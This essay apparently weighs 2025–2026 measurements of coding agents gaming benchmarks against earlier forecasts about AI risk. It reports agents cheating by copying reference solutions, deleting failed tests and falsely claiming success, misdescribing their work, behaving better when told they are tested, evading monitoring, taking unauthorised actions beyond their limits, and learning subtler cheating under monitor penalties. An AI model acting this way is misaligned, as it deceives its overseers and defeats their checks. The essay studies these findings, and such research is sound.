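| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
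| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex (OpenAI) | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed the same 49 tasks, and Fable 5.1 passed 36 of them. The violation rate probably rose more from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 than the table shows, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. If all of Opus 4.7's attempts passed and each had the same independent chance p of a violation, then 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.245, and p is about 9 percent.

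The fall in the violation rate is harder to interpret, because a model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it, and failed tasks aren't counted. Luo and colleagues checked for this effect on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5 had violations in 24 of them (67 percent), so the missing tasks explain only about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

Benchmark scores fell along with the violations, but the number of earned passes rose. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, but the judges accepted only 13 of Fable 5's passes as earned, compared with 32 of Fable 5.1's. Earned passes rose from 31 of 104 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92 for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier models may have been able to do more of these tasks than their earned passes suggest, since an agent that looks up an answer doesn't show whether it could have found one itself.

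Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment. They used each model's existing test set-up, so the reference solution may have been inaccessible in some of the latest runs. Results on their other four benchmarks support this caution. No model had a violation rate above 13 percent on any of them, which suggests that violations were unusually easy on SWE-Bench Pro. On three of the four, Fable 5.1's rate was no lower than Fable 5's, though each of those rates reflects at most two tasks with violations. GPT-6 Astra had almost no violations on any benchmark.

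The audit also depends on language models as judges. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This is little evidence of the judges' accuracy on harder cases, where people disagree. But an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding software, supports the high figures for models before the drop. Luo and colleagues report that Cursor examined 731 runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and found the agent looking up the published fix in 57 percent.

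### Benchmarks where stronger models game less

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that gaming decreases as models become more capable. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. In the database task, the tests that the agent can see check each type of query separately, while hidden tests combine them, as real users would. *SpecBench* measures gaming as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, so an agent that passes every visible test and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points.

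Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden tests were lower. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero, and it grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

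Zhao and colleagues describe one flagrant case, a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that had memorised the test inputs. But their measure also counts honest failure. An agent that builds each part of a database properly but can't make the parts work together produces the same gap as one that cheats. Agents that program better make fewer such mistakes, so the gap would shrink with capability even if the tendency to cheat stayed the same. They also measure capability crudely, by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

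*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, that can be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 percent of cases. Capability doesn't explain the difference, since o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of cases even though it completed almost as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 (87.9 versus 88.5 percent).

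Training explains more. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the same architecture and initial training on text as DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in only 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Within the line-ups of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google too, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more. Thaman notes that the two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, so comparing them can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

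All 13 models also cheated more on harder versions of the same tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took about 23 steps to solve honestly instead of 12. The two models that had never cheated before did so at rates of 1.8 and 1.2 percent. In chains of linked tasks, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first one where the agent couldn't check its own work. This fits the idea that shortcuts are most useful where honest success is hard. If developers keep giving stronger models harder jobs, a low cheating rate on last year's tasks is a poor guide to the rate on next year's.

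### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as gaming | Counted over | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Judges find a knowing way round the task | Tasks the model passed | Rises steeply, then falls |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible score exceeds hidden score | Finished programs | Falls with capability, never to zero |
| Thaman | Rules applied to the logs detect a shortcut | All attempts | Varies with the kind of training |

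The same behaviour can count as gaming on one of these measures and not on another. Copying a complete reference solution is a violation in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, but the copied program would probably pass both the visible and the hidden tests in SpecBench, leaving a gap of zero.

The rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed on 41.5 percent of attempts, but only 26.1 percent of attempts were honest passes. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 37 percent of all passes but about 15 percent of all attempts.

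The amount of cheating found also depends on how thoroughly auditors look. Before Dreadnode's audit, others had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs on a similar set of tasks.

These results do not show a single relationship between gaming and capability. Violations on SWE-Bench Pro rose steeply across several generations of stronger models, then fell with the latest ones, so the data rule out both a steady decline on every measure and a steady rise.

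### Closing the loopholes

An engineer who finds agents cheating can change the environment, the instructions or the model. Changing the environment works well. When Thaman hid files that agents should not read, protected the grader and checked intermediate steps, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of cases, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Because these fixes don't change the model, they have to remove every opportunity to cheat.

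Luo and colleagues show how easily a repair can miss an exploit. They fixed three tasks. In one, they blocked the route an agent had used to reach the protected solution. The old exploit failed when replayed, but one of seven new attempts read a second copy of the protected material elsewhere in the environment. After the researchers removed that copy, no new attempt reached the material. In another task, three models had downloaded a published description of a robot instead of reconstructing it from its parts. With internet access blocked, one of nine new attempts passed honestly.

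Two Chinese developers have described similar measures in training, where they matter more because training reinforces whatever succeeds. According to Luo and colleagues, Xiaomi uses an agent to probe its training environments for leaks, checking known exploits and searching for new ones. DeepSeek found its agents looking for answers through unintended paths, so it restricted their access to files and networks. The company stresses that engineers must keep watching and tightening the environment as models improve.

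Punishing the model itself carries a different risk, that it will learn to cheat more subtly. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of crude cheating and 20 percent of subtle cheating, and training gives +1 for undetected success, −1 for getting caught and 0 for failure. On a task where honest work succeeds 40 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.4 for honest work, 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for crude cheating, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for subtle cheating. Training would therefore eliminate crude cheating and reinforce the subtle kind. METR warned of this in 2025, citing OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in ways that are harder to detect. It recommended using monitors to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program. It also advised researchers to look more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared.

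### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions reduce cheating more than they did with o3, but not reliably. In the Dreadnode audit that Kouremetis describes, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the harshest of three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the warnings made cheating more common. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for published answers towards probing the test system. Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, so the figures for single models are rough.

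Rejecting a cheat may do little to stop it from spreading among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had not.

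The experiments probably overstate how often agents cheat on their own initiative, because agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which they could reasonably read as permission. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Vaid counts this as weak protection, but the rate is close to the 33 percent who cheated with nothing to copy. If the two experiments are comparable, the reviewer may have stopped the cheat from spreading while leaving the agents' original tendency in place.

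### The low rates of late 2026

By December 2026 some models cheated rarely even on tests designed to tempt them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

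Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, and it counts other behavior besides tampering with a score. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The same average can result from very different patterns of cheating. A mean of 0.8 percent could come from cheating in one run out of a hundred in most scenarios, or from a 20 percent rate in one scenario and none in the other 24. The second pattern would worry a user whose work resembled that one scenario. Highly capable models that different companies released within months of one another cheated at rates from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, so the low rates depend on something that some developers have done and others have not.

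Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a willingness to cheat, more common in a model.

A low rate of one kind of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a low rate of others. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on SWE-Bench Pro, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

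### Behaviour that changes under test

Some of the fall may come from models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (11 November 2026), reports an experiment with a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added sentence said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

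The simplest reading is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes somebody is measuring it. If so, tests that it recognises will underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere. But the sentence is also a hint that conduct matters, much as Hoang's definition was for GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 may respond more readily to hints. peralice used a single environment, chose the wording that an earlier experiment had suggested would reveal the most, and called the work very tentative.

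On a benchmark of honeypots that peralice's group was still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, and hardly ever outside two environments. At first peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged honest work, but a closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. Peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 takes obvious bait much less often than Opus 5.5 but misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as much, which would mean that specification gaming persisted even as its most obvious forms became rarer.

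Anthropic's audits indicate that its models are increasingly aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, summarises the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored how far the model's belief that it was being tested had shaped a real choice. The score reached the company's threshold in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic's published guidelines allow its models to notice a test but ask them to behave the same whether or not they are being tested. cheema objects that the report doesn't say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it made the results look better or worse.

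Chinese models' awareness of tests rose within a few months from near zero to almost the level of US models, according to a research lab's findings reported in Chow (2026), *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

Records of ordinary use avoid much of this difficulty, because the agent is doing somebody's real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research group Transluce. In about 2 percent of them (roughly 170), the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about as many it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so.

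A 2 percent rate is far below most of the benchmark figures, which come from tasks that researchers chose because shortcuts were available or tempting. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so they may not represent coding agents in general. Because they date from before August 2026, they also include none of the models with the lowest test scores.

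## Whether the recurrence tells the views apart

The table lists what holders of each view predicted before 2020. "No forecast" means they took no position that later evidence could contradict.

| View | Gaming recurs in new kinds of system | Gaming persists as systems become more capable | Gaming survives deliberate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk theory | Yes | Yes, in the 2016 papers | Partly, and very capable systems may hide it |
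| Chronic-problem view | Yes | No forecast | Each repair holds, but new exploits follow |
| Fixable-fault view | Some cases, until engineers correct them | No forecast | No |
| Understanding view | Only in systems that misread people | No, it declines | No forecast |
| Feedback view | Less often as reward models improve | No forecast | No, if the feedback is accurate and continues |

Every view in the table allows for some gaming, so a list of incidents is weak evidence for choosing between them. Recurrence counts most against the understanding view, because language models have gamed tasks even when they could state that the user would not want it.

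Only risk theorists and holders of the understanding view forecast how greater capability would affect specification gaming, and they made opposite predictions. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 don't show which group was right, since they include a steep rise, a steep fall and several benchmarks with no clear trend.

The repair column is the most useful because holders of four of the five views made definite predictions there, but it is also the hardest to check. If agents game fewer tasks after developers have worked on the problem, the repair may have succeeded, or the remaining gaming may have moved to places where nobody looks.

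### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative guesses, meant to make the comparison easier to follow. They concern two observations, that language models game their objectives and that visible gaming falls steeply after developers try to remove it. The feedback view is left out because its builders tied their forecast to a level of accuracy they never specified.

| View | Probability of recurrence | Probability of a steep fall after repair, given recurrence | Probability of both |
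|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Chronic-problem view | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fixable-fault view | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Understanding view | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Risk theory gets 0.3 for the fall because its holders doubted in 2016 that repairs would do more than reduce the problem. The fixable-fault view gets only 0.7 because developers may decide that a tolerable fault isn't worth fixing. The understanding view gets 0.5 because its holders made no forecast about repairs.

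A reader who starts with 25 percent on each view would, after recurrence alone, put about 35 percent each on risk theory and the chronic-problem view, 23 on the fixable-fault view and 8 on the understanding view. Risk theory gains 10 points because gaming was less likely on the last two views, but it gains no ground on the chronic-problem view. The steep fall then lowers risk theory to 22 percent, below its starting point, and leaves the chronic-problem view at 36 and the fixable-fault view at 34.

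A risk theorist can reasonably object to the 0.3, because Bostrom's treacherous turn gave a reason before 2020 to expect capable systems to hide their gaming. The theorist might give even odds that current models can do this. A steep fall in visible gaming would be 90 percent likely if they can and 30 percent likely if they can't, which averages to 0.6. This raises the product for risk theory from 0.27 to 0.54, the highest of the four. Risk theory's final probability becomes 36 percent, about what it was after the recurrence, so the fall in visible gaming no longer counts against it.

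But the probabilities of a fall and of no fall have to add up to one, so a theorist who raises the probability of a fall from 0.3 to 0.6 when rates fall can't go back to 0.3 when the next model cheats. With the original 0.3, the probability of visible gaming that continued despite repair was 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on risk theory and 0.45 on the chronic-problem view, so continued gaming would have favoured risk theory by 1.4 to one. With 0.6, the probability on risk theory is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the same observation favours the chronic-problem view by 1.25 to one. The reader would then put 33 percent on risk theory if gaming continued and 36 percent if it fell, so the outcome would make little difference to their view.

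A theorist who accepts the revised figure must also accept that, given the fall and assuming that risk theory is true, the odds that the models are hiding their gaming are three to one (0.45 to 0.15). Researchers can test this by comparing what models do when they think somebody is checking with what they do when they think nobody is.

Even a positive result from that test might not restore risk theory's lead. Charles Ofria's digital organisms came to behave differently under inspection without understanding it. Holders of the chronic-problem view can use that case to justify raising their own figure from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the two products equal at 0.54. The evidence would favour risk theory only if researchers found that models conceal their gaming because they have worked out what the developers would do, and not merely that training removed the kinds of gaming it could detect.

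### Whether the sceptics meant language models

Defenders of the sceptics can say that the sceptics were never writing about language models. Mitchell's 2019 article criticised "current discussions of superhuman A.I.", and no system in 2025 was superhuman in general. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. He wrote that researchers had machines that invented their own strategies in games and simple simulations, but no good design for one that could do so in the real world. Until they had the beginnings of one, he thought, the participants were arguing about "the sex of angels". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he still thinks danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models cannot truly plan.

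If this excuses the sceptics, it also limits what risk theorists can claim. Anyone who excludes language models from Mitchell's forecast because they aren't generally intelligent must also exclude them from Bostrom's, which concerned superintelligence. In that case, neither forecast has been tested yet. It would be inconsistent to count the models as a success for Bostrom but outside the scope of Mitchell's argument, or as a failure for Mitchell but too weak to test Bostrom's.

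Several writers on both sides did not limit their claims in this way. Russell wrote that the problem would affect relatively unintelligent systems, and Amodei and colleagues were writing about the learning agents of their time and those that would follow. Pinker illustrated his argument with a robot told to grab a waiter. A fair comparison uses these statements, and by that comparison the evidence from language models supports Russell and Amodei and counts against Pinker.

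LeCun's condition is harder to apply because he never said how much independence would count as autonomy, which leaves his forecast open indefinitely. A coding agent that finds a second copy of the solution after engineers have blocked the first has come up with a new strategy, though in software rather than the physical world. But an agent that cheats on a test that carries no reward is probably repeating a habit from training, which fits his 2019 description of systems that only carry out what they have learned.

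However, LeCun applied the rest of his view to language models in his October 2026 remarks about fine-tuning. In the same remarks, 박 reports, he said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Researchers have measured most of the gaming in software. A defender therefore cannot dismiss these cases by saying that LeCun had a different kind of machine in mind, at least when defending his claim about correcting faults.

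### Denying catastrophe without denying gaming

Another defence is that the sceptics were arguing about extinction and did not dispute that badly specified systems misbehave. Much of what they wrote supports this. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a blog post, gives Pinker's reply to a critic, Torres, who had objected that Pinker's book counted Russell among the experts unworried by AI. Pinker called the existential threat "completely hypothetical". He pointed out that Russell's own article listed five ways people would manage the risks, and he took these as reasons to think that the apocalyptic fears had been ill-conceived from the start. By relying on them, he accepted that there would be risks to manage. LeCun, who had also granted that good objectives are hard to design, wrote in the 2019 thread that existential threats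 "have to be explicitly designed as such".

This defence is largely correct, and it weakens the risk theorists' claim to a successful prediction. But it doesn't cover sceptics who denied catastrophe because they thought capable systems would not game their objectives. Pinker gave several reasons in the Popular Science article. One was that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a simple request, and language models that knowingly cheat count against that reason. Another was that people would never give an AI control of the universe "without testing how it works". That depends on the tests being informative, and it looks weaker now that some models change their behaviour when told in the prompt that they are in a benchmark. A third was that a machine would be stuck without human cooperation, since it would need factories, energy and materials from all over the world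 to build even a better processor. Cheating on coding tasks is not evidence for or against that reason, so Pinker's conclusion could still be right even though one of the reasons for it has been refuted and another weakened.

Russell answered LeCun's remark about explicit design with the example of climate change. He wrote that the fossil-fuel companies were built to maximise profit, not to threaten humanity, yet they foresaw global warming five decades ago and outwitted everyone else in a campaign to go on burning carbon. If he is right, leaving a variable out of an objective can do near-existential damage without anyone intending it. But these companies consist of people, who have legal rights, political allies and decades in which to use them. The example shows that an accidental threat is possible, though it is weak evidence of how probable one is when the optimiser is a program that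 its developers can switch off.

### Chosen quotations and chosen tests

Pinker, Mitchell and LeCun are a poor sample of what people expected. On the illustrative figures, recurrence favors risk theory over the understanding view by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to one, but does not favor it over the chronic-problem view. Anyone who collects only famous quotations, and so treats the understanding view as the only rival, will find the prediction much more impressive than it was.

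*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a recent argument in this style. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu for their company Mechanize, quotes the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models. Among them are a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and the ChatGPT update that flattered its users. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these look just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts, in contrast to a theory they attribute to AI companies, that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Some people at those companies may have believed this, but someone who thought it was *hard* to make AIs behave, and who expected developers to keep working at it with partial success, would not have been surprised by the cheating or the flattery.

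The risk theorists' side of the comparison is selected too. Of everything they wrote before 2020, the forecast by Amodei and colleagues fits the later record best, partly because it was the most specific and partly because people looking for a successful forecast already know to cite that paper. The paper is also optimistic about AI in general, which puts it closer to the chronic-problem view than Yudkowsky's writings are.

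Selection also affects the evidence about language models, because researchers design many of the tests to tempt a model into cheating. Suppose that, even if the understanding view is right, each scenario has a 5 percent chance of producing a knowing cheat through some quirk of training. Under that view, a researcher who tries 25 independent scenarios and reports any cheating has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.95²⁵). If risk theory makes finding cheating 95 percent likely with either one scenario or 25, the likelihood ratio in its favor drops from 19 with one scenario to about 1.3 with 25.

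The remedy is to count failures as well as successes, as the better studies do, and to look at ordinary work. Transluce found a 2 percent rate of serious misrepresentation in such work, whereas a version of the understanding view strong enough to rule out gaming would imply a rate near zero. Neither risk theorists nor holders of the chronic-problem view ever forecast a rate, so the difference between 2 percent and 60 percent doesn't help to choose between their views.

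A tempting test is especially informative when a model passes it without recognising it as a test. Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it remarked on being tested in 41 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

### Explaining the record afterwards

Barnett and his colleagues complained more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares never predict anything. They wrote that the two did not foresee language models or expect models this capable to be so easy to make friendly, yet always found that events fit their theory. They compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with such a plot, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

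The complaint is fair about motives that a model supposedly hides in every conversation, but less fair about gaming. Yudkowsky co-wrote the 2016 agenda, which made a forecast that would have been wrong if repairs had become steadily easier.

A version of Barnett and colleagues' charge also applies to them. They argue that all six behaviours on the list are distinctly human, so a "human drives" theory explains them better than alien drives. But people do honest work and tell their superiors unwelcome truths, as well as cheating on tests and flattering them, so a theory that refers to human drives in general fits either kind of behaviour. Their more definite claim, made in November 2025, was that OpenAI had made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and patching them. This is the fixable-fault view. Anyone who took it to predict steady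 improvement would have been surprised by the steep rise in violations on SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, and reassured by the fall that followed.

*'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, which was also an explanation after the event. It may be true, but if any failure of the system can later be blamed on its surroundings, no incident could count against his view. According to Forlini's headline, he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, and it would help to know what sort of incident would have concerned him.

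Risk theorists faced the opposite problem when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and called it its most aligned model. When OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very difficult cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went for it in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. Several writers on AI risk took Astra's result as a bad sign. Yudkowsky wrote that he had expected from the beginning that people would solve the easier problems of weak systems and then believe they had mastered AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought the results were consistent with a model that was as strongly motivated by its score as before, but had learned that graders would catch more kinds of cheating. He noted that training against known exploits can reduce the measured rate of cheating to zero without removing the underlying tendency.

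OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, replied that the improvement came from general techniques that the company had been developing long before the Hugging Face incident. He said the planted shortcut was a recent addition and unlike anything in the model's reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check this without knowing more about the training. In more realistic simulations of its employees' coding work, OpenAI found about half as many serious problems with Astra as with Sol, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 56 percent to zero. The difference fits both Greenblatt's suspicion and a general improvement that works best on blatant cases.

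Another critic was accused of treating any number as bad news. The critic replied that a reduction of up to roughly 50 to 75 percent would have been good news, and that only a larger reduction, where a model "almost never" takes the bait, is suspicious. This position can be consistent, and probabilities show what it requires. One hypothesis about a new model is that developers have taught it only to avoid getting caught, and the other is that they have made it less inclined to cheat. The probabilities that follow are also invented.

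| Result compared with the previous model | Probability if the model only avoids getting caught | Probability if it is less inclined to cheat | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| Moderate fall | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Fall to almost zero | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Both extremes raise the probability of the suspicious hypothesis, so the moderate result has to lower it. A reader who starts at even odds ends at 57 percent after a zero, 20 percent after a moderate result and 82 percent after the other extreme. Weighted by how probable each result is, these average exactly 50 percent, the starting point, and this holds for any choice of figures, so no table could make every result raise the suspicion. A zero is only weak evidence of concealment, because in these figures a real repair produces it 30 percent of the time. It would be strong evidence only if a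 real repair rarely produced it.

The critic gave the range of 50 to 75 percent after seeing the zero, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction for this release, though it could for the next one. The same holds for Yudkowsky's statement that he always expected the reassuring phase. The expectation itself is old, since by 2014 Bostrom had published a story in which an industry concludes from falling accident rates that smarter AI is safer. But his story was about systems able to plan around their overseers, and whether Astra is one is the point in dispute.

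### Which claim the evidence supports

Suppose everyone sets aside the rival views and agrees that gaming by language models supports AI risk theory. That theory, T, still combines two claims. The proxy claim, A, is that capable systems pursue imperfectly specified objectives and so keep gaming them. The catastrophe claim, C, is that in sufficiently capable systems this leads to harm that people can't reverse.

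If A alone yields the evidence E, then adding C doesn't change how probable E is:

P(E | A and C) = P(E | A).

Bayes' theorem then gives

P(C | A and E) = P(C | A) × P(E | A and C) / P(E | A) = P(C | A).

Someone who accepts A should be exactly as confident in C after seeing the gaming as before.

The whole theory becomes more probable, but only because A does. Suppose a reader gives A a probability of 50 percent, and C a probability of 10 percent if A is true, so that T starts at 5 percent. If gaming in language models is nine times as probable when A is true as when it is false, observing it raises A to 90 percent and T to 9 percent. The theory's probability has nearly doubled, but the reader still gives a 10 percent chance that gaming, where it persists, ends in catastrophe.

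For a reader who held the chronic-problem view and was already 95 percent sure of A, even this gain almost disappears. The same evidence raises A from 95 to 99.4 percent and T from 9.5 to 9.9 percent. So the recurrence of gaming should have worried few people other than those who had expected capable systems not to do it.

Philosophers call a more extreme version the problem of irrelevant conjunction. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) describes the difficulty for simple accounts of confirmation, on which evidence for a hypothesis also confirms that hypothesis joined to any other, however irrelevant. In a stock example, Kepler's laws of planetary orbits support Newton's mechanics, so they also support the combination of Newton's mechanics and creationism. A common Bayesian response is that the combination gains support, but less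 than the relevant part does on its own. In the example with the 50 percent reader, A gains 40 points and T gains 4.

Risk theorists derive both the proxy claim and the prediction of catastrophe from one mechanism, strong optimisation of an objective that leaves things out, whereas creationism has no such link to Newton's theory. They could argue that each sign of this mechanism makes its more extreme effects more likely. That is a reason to doubt the equation above, which holds only if C makes no difference to the probability of gaming. The equation seems to hold for ordinary gaming. Goodhart and Campbell expected measures to fail in this way without any belief about machines taking over, and Amodei and colleagues forecast more reward hacking without relying on such a belief.

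*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), a report for AI Impacts, shows more clearly what C requires beyond A. Some systems must pursue goals consistently over long periods, know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training, and seek power to reach their goals. People must then lose control permanently. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming but no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals differed from people's, and judged the overall case "concerning but inconclusive".

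Some later observations bear on these further steps. Models that recognise tests have at least part of the awareness that Hadshar listed. Agents that broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to an evaluation gained unauthorised access as a means to an end, which is closer to power-seeking than writing special cases to pass a test. A single incident of this kind is better evidence for C than another thousand cases of hard-coding to pass tests, because it would be less surprising if C were true. Its weight still depends on how probable such an incident is if C is false, and LeCun's leaky sandboxes are one explanation that makes it fairly probable.

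An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute is more informative because it varied the conditions. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks. In some runs the model attacked software projects outside its assigned target, writing malicious contributions and inventing identities to win the developers' trust. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The model went to considerable lengths to reach its goal, as risk theorists feared, but it nearly always respected explicit limits, which an agent determined to reach the goal would not do. The model often noted that the environment might be simulated, so the figures may not hold outside the test.

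Severity matters as well as power-seeking. Hadshar argues that gaming does large-scale harm only if the fault is subtle enough that developers still deploy the system where the stakes are high, and if it then leads to results far from what they intended. A health-care screening system shows that even a fairly simple program can have a fault this subtle. It predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients because their access to care is worse, so the system rated them as healthier than equally ill White patients. The developers deployed it without noticing. The case counts against the part of the chronic-problem view that says people see failures and correct them before they do much damage. It is not evidence for irreversible loss of control, because the program had no goals beyond its next prediction and outside researchers could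 expose the fault.

The six researchers Hadshar's team interviewed all worked on existential risk, and several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern about power-seeking. One gave conceptual arguments about 60 percent of the weight and examples 40 percent, but admitted the numbers were made up. Another agreed that the details of what current systems can do mattered little to their view of the world. If so, their confidence should have changed little whether or not language models cheated.
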